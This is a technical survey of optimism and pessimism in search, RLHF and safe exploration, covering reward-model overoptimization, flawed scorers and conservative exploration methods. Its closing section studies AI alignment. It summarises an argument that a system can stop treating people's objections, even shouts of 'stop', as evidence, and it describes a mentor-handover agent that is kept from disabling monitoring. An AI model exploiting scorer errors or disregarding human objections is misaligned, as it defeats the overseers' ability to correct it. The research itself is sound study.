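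Nabail and colleagues also reversed the bonus at test time, so that the planner avoided uncertain actions. Success on the drawer task fell from 77.7 to 30.8 per cent, and success on the other three tasks they tested also fell. They suggest that the ensembles' uncertainty is useful for exploration but is a poor measure of risk. However, the comparison appears to change both the bonus and how actions are chosen, because UBP2's standard evaluation uses the learned policy, while the reversed bonus requires the planner.

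Bakshi and Bose tested a planner of this kind that keeps searching after the labels have stopped. It was inspired by UBP2 and used the same sampling method to maximize the average score from five fixed scorers plus one standard deviation across them. With a perfect scorer, it was the strongest search method in the study. With learned scorers, it opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs with synthetic labels and in none with human labels. On the plate task, it never succeeded, and its return was 68, compared with 1,111 for the copied policy.

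The collapse persisted when Bakshi and Bose removed the optimism bonus, and when they limited the planner to the same amount of search as MPPI. Optimism therefore can't be the main cause, since searching hard for the highest average score was enough to produce the failure. The result doesn't contradict UBP2's success during training, where new labels kept correcting the reward model and the planner stopped when the labels ran out.

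## Search and exploration bonuses in language models

Developers run the same kind of search on language models when they generate many candidate answers and keep the one a scorer rates highest. As with robots choosing among sampled actions, the search can raise or lower performance, depending on the scorer. Developers also search against scorers during training, by adjusting the model until its answers score well. If people keep labelling new answers during training, an exploration bonus can influence which answers they see.

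### Beam search with two scorers

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies beam search, which builds an answer one reasoning step at a time. At each step of a search of width k, the model writes k continuations of each of the k partial answers, a scorer rates the k² candidates, and the search keeps the k best. At width 1, the model writes a single answer, so the scorer has no influence.

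The study compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first, perplexity, measures how surprising a text is to the model that wrote it. It needs no extra training, and the search favours the least surprising text. The second, a process reward model, is a separate network trained to estimate the probability that a reasoning step is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

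| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, trained scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, trained scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, trained scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With the trained scorer, increasing the width from 1 to 4 improved results by between 3.4 points (Qwen) and 8.9 points (Mistral). With perplexity, the same change made no real difference to Qwen and lowered Mistral's result by 3.9 points and Llama's by 5.4. The losses are less certain than the gains. Llama's result of 54.3 has a standard error of 3.4, so its loss is only about one and a half standard errors if the results at the two widths are independent. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise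 than that because the same questions appear at every width.

Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's answers in high-school biology, where wider search with perplexity lowered accuracy from 63.0 to 59.7 per cent. In one case, the search chose a path to a wrong answer over a path to the right one because their scores differed by 0.009. In 44 per cent of 2,770 selections, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1. Dalal and colleagues treat such small margins as a sign that the scorer can't support a wider search. This sign is rough, because the scores can also be close when both candidates are good.

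### Why equal noise cannot explain the losses

Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to the optimizer's curse. They assume that one candidate is correct, that all the others are equally bad, and that every score has independent normal noise of the same size. The highest score among the wrong candidates then rises with the size of the pool, while the correct candidate has only one draw. They predict that search stops helping when the average of that highest wrong score reaches the average score of the correct candidate, which happens at about

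largest useful pool = 1 + e^(gap² / (2 × noise²)).

The gap is the difference in true quality between the correct candidate and the others, and the noise is the standard deviation of the scoring error. A search of width k has k² candidates, so the largest useful width is the square root of the pool size, rounded down.

| Gap divided by noise | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
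| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

By this formula, improving the scorer helps far more than widening the search. For example, when the ratio is 1.5, halving the noise raises the useful pool from 4 candidates to 91.

But the formula doesn't mark the point where search becomes harmful. If all n candidates were equally good, each would have a 1 in n chance of getting the top score. Making one better can only raise its chance. So under the paper's assumptions, picking the top-scored candidate is never worse on average than picking one at random.

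With a ratio of 2 and eight candidates, close to the supposed limit, the correct candidate gets the top score 71 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random pick. With 100 candidates, far beyond the limit, the figures are 32 per cent and 1 per cent. The success rate falls only because the larger pool still contains one correct candidate. If a model writes a correct step one time in eight, a pool of 96 would contain about 12 correct candidates, and the top-scored one would be correct 95 per cent of the time.

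The winning score therefore overstates the candidate's quality, but choosing that candidate does no harm. If the measured losses are real, something else must cause them, such as noise that differs between candidates or errors linked to quality. Suppose half of 16 candidates are correct and score 1 point higher on average than the wrong ones, but the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 1 for correct candidates and 3 for wrong ones. The top-scored candidate is then correct only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random pick. Perplexity could also favour bad steps directly, since a fluent or repetitive step has low perplexity whether or not it is right.

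The experiments don't test the formula either, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure the gap or the noise. They inferred from the accuracy results that the useful width was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the trained scorer. They also point to 25 biology questions where the single answer was right and the wide search's answer was wrong. In all 25, the wide search's answer scored higher. That pattern would appear whatever caused the mistakes, because a search that keeps high-scoring candidates usually ends with a higher score than a single sample.

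Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to compare search widths of 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers and give up on wider search if accuracy doesn't improve.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried pessimism on a simpler search called best-of-N, which picks one of N complete answers. Their measure of uncertainty comes from exploration research. Some optimistic agents train a network to predict certain features of what they observe, and add a bonus where its predictions are poor, since poor predictions suggest something new. Yu and colleagues subtract the prediction error instead. Their method has four steps:

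1. Pass an answer through the first layers of the scorer and record the resulting internal features.
2. Train a small second network to predict these features, using the language model's own answers to a set of training questions.
3. For each new answer, take the squared prediction error as the uncertainty.
4. Subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the score, and choose the answer with the highest result.

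The second network needs no human labels and stays fixed once trained. Yu and colleagues trained it on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters and raised N from 1 to 512. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Scorer alone, best N | Scorer alone, N = 512 | Scorer with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
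|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty turned a loss from searching too widely into a gain, and accuracy at 512 answers was 9.6 points higher than with the scorer alone. The scorer contributed little to that result. The last column shows the accuracy of picking the most familiar answer without using the scorer's ratings, which was nearly as high on GSM8K and higher on both harder sets. Yu and colleagues conclude that the ratings become misleading on problems much harder than those the scorer was trained on.

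The scorer's result on BigBench-Hard is strong evidence that its errors are linked to answer quality. Errors unrelated to quality can at worst reduce accuracy to that of a random answer, so they could explain the fall to 1.7 per cent only if this model's random answers were right less than 2 per cent of the time.

An answer can look familiar even when its reward is uncertain, though. In one example, the scorer ranked a wordy, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. The penalty may therefore work partly by demoting badly formatted answers. This is useful, but it would not help against a wrong answer that looks typical.

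The method also depends on what the second network is trained to predict and on its size. When Yu and colleagues replaced the scorer's features with those of a randomly initialized network, a common choice in exploration research, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers never exceeded 74.9 per cent. A larger second network predicted the scorer's features about twice as accurately but chose slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues think it also learned to predict the features of unusual answers, so its errors no longer distinguished them from ordinary ones.

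### Overoptimization in preference training

Preference training usually starts with a reference model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect comparisons between answers and fit a scorer to people's choices. They then adjust the language model to maximize

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

Here β controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. For any scorer, the best trained model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds relative to another by 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. When β is small, even modest scoring errors can determine what the model writes. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with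 Human Feedback*, note that the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, were around 0.01 to 0.02.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) introduced what are now called overoptimization curves. As optimization continues, the learned score keeps rising, but the rating from a stronger scorer that stands in for human judgement rises at first and then falls.

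The same rise and fall occurs without a separate scorer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, so the scorer is only implicit in the model's probabilities. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the initial model. With DPO, this win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping training at the lowest loss on held-out comparisons did not select the best version.

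Their remedy, PEPO, is a pessimistic ensemble that splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains one member model on each, and gives an answer a high probability only if every member does. With three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, the win rate rose and then stayed level. PEPO reached 76.1 per cent on Llama and 87.2 per cent on Mistral, while the better of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7 and 82.8 per cent. Adding more members to the smaller models lowered the win rate because each member had less data.

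Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs data about only one good policy, the same advantage that pessimism has in other problems with fixed data. But the proof covers a finite list of prompts and answers and requires many more members than they used in their experiments, so the experiments support the method more than the theorem does. Even for one prompt with two possible answers, 95 per cent confidence takes 16 members.

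### Mean plus or minus variance

Several rules for combining an ensemble's scores are in use. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula with two signs. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain and replace it with a single effective reward:

optimistic: β × log(average of e^(r/β))

pessimistic: −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

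The rule for the best trained model weights each answer by e^(r/β). When r is uncertain, the optimistic version averages this weight over the possible values of r. The highest values have the most influence on the average, so uncertainty raises the result. In the pessimistic version, an imaginary opponent can change the probabilities of the possible rewards to make the answer look worse, but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The opponent does best by multiplying each reward's probability by e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low rewards.

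If r has a normal distribution, both versions simplify to

effective reward = mean ± variance / (2β).

With β = 0.1, an answer with a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01 and an adjustment of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. A second answer with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.09 and an adjustment of 0.45. The last column is for a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

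| Rule | Answer with mean 1.0 | Answer with mean 0.9 | Share of each after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1.05 | 1.35 | 5% and 95% |
| Mean only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 73% and 27% |
| Pessimistic | 0.95 | 0.45 | 99% and 1% |

The optimistic rule ranks the less certain answer higher when β is below 0.4, while the pessimistic rule ranks the more certain answer higher. Above β = 0.4, the adjustments are too small to make up for the 0.1 difference in means, so the optimistic rule also ranks the answer with mean 1.0 higher. At β = 0.02, the less certain answer's effective reward would be 3.15 under the optimistic rule and −1.35 under the pessimistic rule.

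The ensemble rules are special cases of the pessimistic version. The effective reward approaches the members' average score as β becomes very large, and their lowest score as β approaches zero. Another common rule, subtracting a multiple of the variance, is exact if the rewards are normally distributed.

The variance rule can be too pessimistic when an ensemble splits into two camps. Suppose eight scorers rate an answer 1 and two rate it 0. At β = 0.1, the exact pessimistic reward is 0.16, but the variance rule gives −0.09, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because estimating the exact formula reliably takes more scores. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

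The formula doesn't settle which sign to use or how large the adjustment should be. If the goal is only to maximize average reward after the KL penalty, the planner should use the mean, since an answer's expected reward doesn't depend on its variance. The optimistic version has no term for what the planner will learn from trying an uncertain answer, so it can't show that exploring is worthwhile. Hahami and colleagues also use the same β for both the penalty on moving away from the reference model and the opponent's penalty for distorting the rewards. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two values need not match.

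Adding the variance as a bonus or subtracting it as a penalty also requires a variance that reflects the scorer's real errors. If an ensemble's members share their errors, the variance is too small and neither adjustment has much effect.

### A bonus that changes nothing

Optimism has a clearer purpose in online preference training. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers, people or a judge choose between them, and developers update the scorer and then the model. Without an exploration bonus, the model tries new answers only through random sampling and may never write a good answer that the reference model rarely produces.

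Several methods therefore add an exploration bonus when training the scorer. Among scorers that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favours the one under which the best trained model would achieve the highest value. This closely resembles the optimistic search over models that works in Markov decision processes.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the standard form of this bonus has no effect under a KL penalty, because training with or without it leads to the same set of models. Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, so a scorer that rates two answers 5 and 4 predicts the same choices, and leads to the same trained model, as one that rates them 2 and 1. But the first scorer's estimated value is 3 higher. The bonus can therefore reward higher scores overall without making any unfamiliar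 answer more likely.

With some other penalties, the bonus makes matters worse. It most strongly favours answers that the reference model already writes often, which pulls the trained model back towards the reference.

Li and colleagues propose a corrected bonus that more strongly encourages answers the reference model rarely writes. Its simplest form under a KL penalty lowers the probability of answers drawn from the reference model. To avoid suppressing good answers, they apply it only to the rejected answer in each pair. They also show that the practical versions of earlier methods already satisfy their condition for optimism, because those implementations departed from the theory. The proof of failure therefore applies more to the published formula than to the code people ran.

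Their condition also differs from the usual meaning of optimism. It treats an answer as uncertain if the reference model rarely produces it, but many rare answers are nonsense, and nobody is uncertain about their value.

In experiments with three rounds of training, a learned judge compared each trained model with its starting point. Three versions of the corrected bonus raised Mistral's win rate from 78.4 per cent without a bonus to between 79.7 and 81.0 per cent, and Llama's from 73.1 to between 74.3 and 75.0 per cent. The gains are small, and the variety of the answers hardly changed. Since the bonus acts on rejected answers, part of the gain may come from training the model more strongly against poor answers rather than from exploration.

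A test on harder mathematics gave clearer results. Li and colleagues kept about 12,000 problems that the starting model could not solve within two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. On the AIME 2025 competition, DPO without a bonus solved 23.2 per cent of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, while the three versions with a bonus solved between 28.2 and 29.5 per cent. On OlympiadBench, the figure rose from 57.8 per cent without a bonus to between 64.6 and 65.8 per cent with one. These conditions favour optimism because good answers were rare at the start and a reliable check could correct any overestimate.

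### Comparisons that cannot correct an overestimate

VPO, an earlier optimistic method, prevents the shift in overall scores by measuring rewards relative to a fixed mixture of answers called the calibration policy. Li and Yan prove that it can still explore very badly because of the pairs of answers it selects to compare.

Suppose there are three answers, X worth 1 and Y and Z worth 0, and the reference model writes each equally often. The calibration policy chooses X more than half the time. VPO draws both answers in each pair from the current model, so X has a 4 in 9 chance of being missing from the first comparison. The scorer then has no data on how X compares with the others. Since the bonus measures rewards mainly relative to X, it favours a scorer that puts X at the bottom of the allowed range and at least one of the others at the top.

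If that range runs from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the next model writes X at most about once in 22,000 answers. It keeps producing Y and Z, and comparing them reveals nothing about X. The model has at least a 16 per cent chance of losing at least 0.5 per round for about 11,000 rounds, counting both reward and KL penalty. This number of rounds grows exponentially with 1/β.

A comparison between two overrated answers shows only which one is better, so unlike a trial in a bandit problem, it can't bring their estimates down. More comparisons therefore don't correct the overestimates that cause the planner to choose these answers.

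Li and Yan show that an obvious fix, drawing one answer from the current model and the other from the reference model, fails when the reference model is poor. Two related methods, XPO and SELM, can be understood as drawing answers this way. If the reference model nearly always writes a bad answer, two good answers of different quality will both win almost every comparison against it, so the data won't show which is better. The loss they prove in this case is much smaller, at least 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

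Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model, and replacing the fixed calibration policy with the latest model. The comparisons become more informative as the models improve. Over T rounds, the regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 when β is 0.1, and has no exponential factor. The earlier methods' bounds grow as √T but include a factor exponential in 1/β. Li and Yan's proof covers a single prompt with a finite set of answers, and they report no experiments.

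### Greedy sampling under a KL penalty

Online preference training may not need an exploration bonus. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a method that fits a scorer to the comparisons, finds the best model for that scorer and uses both without adjusting for uncertainty. For each new comparison, the method draws one answer from this model and one from the reference model.

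The KL penalty keeps greedy selection from dropping the best answer after a few unlucky results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best model for any scorer gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. An underrated answer therefore keeps appearing, and its estimate can recover. In Li and Yan's example with X, Y and Z, a third of the answers drawn from the reference model would be X.

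Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy method's regret grows only as log T. The √T lower bound for ordinary bandits doesn't apply because regret here includes the KL penalty. The best model under that measure is random, and a small error in the scorer changes it only slightly.

The bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β). *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an optimistic method with an explicit uncertainty bonus, defined as the most that two candidate scorers can disagree about a new pair relative to their disagreement on past pairs. Like Li and Yan's method, it compares answers from the current and previous models. The bonus can tighten the guarantee. Under a KL penalty, the method's regret bound also grows logarithmically with T, but its factor is 1/β instead of e^(1/β).

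| β | Factor in the greedy bound | Factor in the optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | 50 |

Li and Yan had conjectured that removing the exponential factor requires regret to grow faster with T. The optimistic bound appears to avoid that trade-off, at least when the maximum reward is fixed at 1. But calculating its bonus requires solving a difficult optimization problem in every round. The same paper offers a second method that avoids this.

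Both columns come from upper bounds on regret, so the real difference between the methods may be much smaller. In the greedy paper's simulations, which used β = 1 and six possible answers, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. The theory also predicts little difference at that setting. These papers do not show that greedy sampling works as well at β = 0.02, where the penalty no longer ensures that the model will try an underrated answer within a realistic number of rounds.

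A similar limit applies when the comparisons are fixed in advance. The number of comparisons the greedy method needs then grows as e^(2/β), a factor of about 500 million at β = 0.1. A strong KL penalty can therefore replace pessimism as well as optimism, but only by keeping the trained model close to the reference.

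## Setting the degree of optimism

The right degree of optimism about an uncertain action depends on what the planner could learn by trying it, how long the planner could use that knowledge, and how much harm a mistake would do. An exploration bonus doesn't account for that harm, because it is the same whether a mistake wastes one click or ends the task.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose a planner has 1,000 rounds left and earns 1 in each by following its usual policy. A new action has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a method that earns an extra 0.05 per round, and a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything the planner could still earn. Otherwise it makes no difference. Then

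expected gain = 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5,

expected loss = 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10.

Trying the action loses 5 on average, but an optimistic planner using a 95 per cent upper bound would still choose it. The best 5 per cent of outcomes are all improvements, so the upper bound is 1,050, compared with 1,000 for the usual policy. A 95 per cent lower bound doesn't reveal the risk either. It excludes the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, which include the disaster, so it is 1,000, the same as for the usual policy. The lower bound falls to 0 only at confidence levels above 99 per cent.

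If the mistake removed only 100 rounds' reward, the expected loss would be 1, and the action would be worth trying whenever more than 200 rounds remained. When the mistake destroys all future reward, a longer horizon doesn't help, because the expected loss grows as fast as the expected gain. The action is then worth trying only if the chance of disaster is below 0.5 per cent. A planner that accepts 100 independent gambles, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

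Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent whose mistakes can lose more than later gains can recover. Each round, it receives a new input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs.

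If the average distance from the familiar input is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms explore this way when they start by trying every action once. But caution does not always reduce regret. Suppose L is 1, there are 1,000 rounds and every input is 1,000 units away. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Trying once would reveal which, but would lose 999 in the bad case. Never trying would forgo 1,000 in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, either choice has an expected regret of about 500.

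Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where the data don't already show that committing is harmful. The region is larger when there are more rounds. The average loss per round goes to zero if the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Safe methods generally need help, such as an adviser, a known safe policy or reliable limits on the damage. In the example with 1,000 rounds, an adviser who could identify a trap in advance would be worth up to 5 units of reward to the planner.

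### Learning the degree of optimism during training

When mistakes are recoverable, a planner can find out from experience how optimistic to be. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice as a bandit problem. Their method, TOP, trains two critics, which are networks that predict future reward, and an actor, which is a network that chooses actions. Training proceeds as follows:

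1. At the start of each episode, TOP picks one of two settings at random, using probabilities it has learned so far.
2. The optimistic setting uses the average of the two critics' predictions. The pessimistic setting subtracts a measure of their disagreement.
3. TOP trains the actor and both critics on the resulting values throughout the episode.
4. It compares the episode's total reward with that of the previous episode, and makes the chosen setting more likely if the reward rose or less likely if it fell.

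If the critics predict 10 and 14, the optimistic value is their average, 12, and the pessimistic value is about 9.2. Moskovitz and colleagues call the average optimistic because learned values tend to be too high, as in Q-learning. In step 4, TOP divides the change in reward by the probability of the chosen setting, so that a setting it rarely picks can still become more likely.

The experiments with TOP covered seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs of a million steps on each. TOP adapts its optimism and also predicts the whole distribution of future reward, so a fair comparison separates the effects of these two changes. The table shows the average reward on four of the tasks.

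| Task | TD3, a standard pessimistic method | TD3 predicting distributions | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,899 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,336 |

Adaptive optimism raised the reward by 9 to 18 per cent on these tasks. When Moskovitz and colleagues fixed the setting for the whole of training, optimism did better on HalfCheetah and pessimism on Hopper. TOP matched the better setting on both. On Ant, it became more pessimistic during the first half of training and then more optimistic, so even the best fixed setting for a task may be wrong for part of the run.

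The designer still has to choose the available settings in advance. TOP also chooses among them based only on changes in measured reward. If a flawed scorer supplied that reward, a setting that exploited the scorer's errors would look like an improvement, and TOP would use it more often.

### Separate policies for exploring and learning

Optimism is useful for deciding what to try, but it can do harm when the planner uses the same optimistic values as training targets. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, therefore train two actors. Their method, DAC, repeats these steps:

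1. The optimistic actor chooses an action in the environment, and DAC stores the result.
2. DAC trains two critics on stored results. To value the next state, it uses the action the pessimistic actor would take there and the lower of the two critics' predictions.
3. It trains the pessimistic actor to choose actions with a high lower value.
4. It trains the optimistic actor to choose actions with a high upper value, with a penalty for moving too far from the pessimistic actor.
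5. If the actors differ by more than a target amount, it lowers the optimism and strengthens the penalty. If they differ by less, it does the opposite.

The penalty keeps the actors similar enough that the stored results include actions the pessimistic actor would choose, so experience can correct the value estimates for those actions. Automatic adjustment lets the same target work on tasks with very different reward scales.

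Nauman and Cygan compared DAC with five other methods on 30 simulated tasks involving walking and handling objects. DAC matched the best competitor's final score with 60 per cent as many steps, and took about 15 per cent more computing time than a standard single-actor method. They then removed parts of DAC and retrained it on 15 of the tasks. In the table, full DAC scores 1.

| Version | 2 training updates per step | 16 training updates per step |
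|---|---|---|
| Optimistic actor alone | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| No penalty for differing | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| No automatic adjustment | 0.91 | 0.87 |

With only the optimistic actor, the same policy is used for exploration, training targets and final evaluation, and performance collapses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having two linked actors, and automatic adjustment adds less. Nauman and Cygan also found that DAC overestimated values no more than the pessimistic methods did.

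Optimistic exploration can even help an agent find a safer policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze with a short route and a long one. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens 15 per cent of the time. The agent must keep its average cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases below 5. The short route costs 4.7 on average but 20 in those worst cases, so only the long route meets this limit.

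A risk-averse agent without optimism found the long route in 60 per cent of runs. In most of the others it took neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to its overestimating the long route's cost. An agent that explored using high estimates of reward and low estimates of worst-case cost found the long route in every run. When the chance of a guard was 10 per cent, the success rates were 30 per cent without optimism and 80 per cent with it. These percentages are rough because each setting had only ten runs. The method aims for a safe final policy but doesn't guarantee safety during training, when the agent may meet the guard many times. DAC has the same limitation because its optimistic actor acts in the real environment.

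### Exploring within a budget

Conservative exploration limits the damage during learning by comparing the planner with a baseline, a policy already known to perform acceptably. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose a fraction α of the baseline's reward that the planner may put at risk. Before each episode, their algorithm uses UCRL2 to propose an optimistic policy. It runs that policy only if

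lower bound on reward so far + lower bound on the new policy's reward ≥ (1 − α) × the baseline's reward over the same period.

Otherwise it runs the baseline. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 10 per cent. After 1,000 rounds of the baseline, the planner has earned 500 and needs only 450, so it has 50 to spare. It can then run a new policy for up to 111 rounds, even if that policy might earn nothing, because the total required after 1,111 rounds is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,111, or just under 500. If the policy does badly, the planner has to rebuild its margin before exploring further.

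This arithmetic is enough for a bandit problem, but when actions have lasting effects, exploring may leave the planner in a state where even the baseline performs poorly for a while. The algorithm therefore adds an allowance that depends on how much the starting state can affect total reward.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that regret still grows as √T, the same rate as UCRL2's. In a stock-control simulation with 70,000 steps, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. At every α tested, the conservative algorithm stayed within the limit throughout the first 15,000 steps, while ordinary UCRL2 often broke it. The conservative algorithm learned more slowly at first, particularly when α was small.

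The guarantee assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. This rules out traps, so the guarantee doesn't cover the action that could destroy all future reward. It also requires valid lower bounds. If the bounds are too high, the algorithm will rely on a margin that doesn't exist.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a similar check. Their planner, SOOPER, has a known safe policy and a limit on total cost, such as damage from collisions. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, it switches to the safe policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9, so the planner may take the action. In a less familiar state with a penalty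 of 4, the total would be 11, so the planner would switch to the safe policy.

SOOPER trains its optimistic policy in simulation, using its learned model. A simulated run ends wherever the safe policy would take over in reality, and the optimistic policy is credited with only a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would collect from there. The optimistic policy therefore learns to avoid these states when it can collect more reward by staying within the safety limit.

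Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the limit on expected cost in every episode. The proof assumes that the safe policy is safe and that the model's error limits contain the true effect of every action in every state, not just on average.

### Whether an AI system's own uncertainty can restrain it

These methods all rely on the planner's estimates of its own uncertainty. Some proposals for AI alignment apply the same idea on a larger scale, with an AI system that stays uncertain about what people value and avoids plans whose value is unclear. The hope is that the system would be uncertain wherever its objective is wrong.

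Yudkowsky argues that a strong search will also find the exceptions. Suppose ordinary plans are worth 0, and their estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. One plan in 1,000 is worth −5 and has errors with a standard deviation of 10, but the system assumes a standard deviation of 1 for every plan. It subtracts 2 (two assumed standard deviations) from each estimate and picks the plan with the highest result.

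| Plans searched | Chance of picking a plan with understated uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 85% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

The subtraction has no effect here because it lowers every estimate by the same amount. If the system used the correct figure of 10 for the bad plans, the chance of picking a bad plan from 10,000 plans would fall to about 4 per cent.

Learning more can remove the protection altogether. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, developers define human values by a flawed formula that refers to people's brains. At first the system has little information about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about its target. Later it scans a brain in detail, applies the formula and concludes that it should give people heroin. It is no longer uncertain about the formula's result, so it no longer treats objections as evidence, even when people shout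 "stop".

A system cautious enough never to understate its uncertainty might never act. Yudkowsky expects that developers would then be tempted to relax the caution in cases that seem safe, and that search would find flaws in their definition of a safe case.

This argument is weaker when the bounds are calibrated. If a lower bound holds for every plan at once, no search can find a plan worth less than its bound. The margin needed to cover many plans is also limited. If errors are normal and their size is known, a 95 per cent lower bound for one plan is about 1.6 standard deviations below the estimate, and about 5.3 is enough for a million plans at once. The system can still act if at least one useful plan has a sufficiently precise estimate.

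Ordinary calibration tests check a much weaker condition. In the example above, the true value is more than two stated standard deviations from the estimate for 4.63 per cent of plans, compared with 4.55 per cent if every stated uncertainty were correct. A test on random plans would be unlikely to detect this difference, even though a search over 10,000 plans usually picks a bad one. Testing the plans that the search proposes, as Bakshi and Bose did with their robot planner, is more informative, but a stronger search may propose different plans and require a new test.

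Even perfect calibration can't correct a wrong target, such as people's approval. The system's uncertainty can make it cautious where it lacks information about its target, but that uncertainty doesn't measure how far the target differs from what people value.

Ebtekar and Cohen propose an agent that is cautious in unfamiliar situations. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designer gives the agent a prior that also allows a reward of −L, a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent considers such a loss unlikely if it continues as before, but it can't rule one out in a new situation. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent earns 0.9 per step. It would switch to a new scheme that could yield 1 per step only if it put the chance of getting −1,000 instead below about 1 in 10,000.

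When the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. This avoids the paralysis Yudkowsky describes, because the agent can hand over control instead of stopping. Mentors also take control at random times, so the agent can learn from their strategies.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor, or better, in almost all steps. They also prove that if a sufficiently short computer program can recognize an event, the agent's own policy never causes that event before a mentor has. For example, if no mentor ever disables a monitoring system, the agent won't either, provided that a short enough program can detect this.

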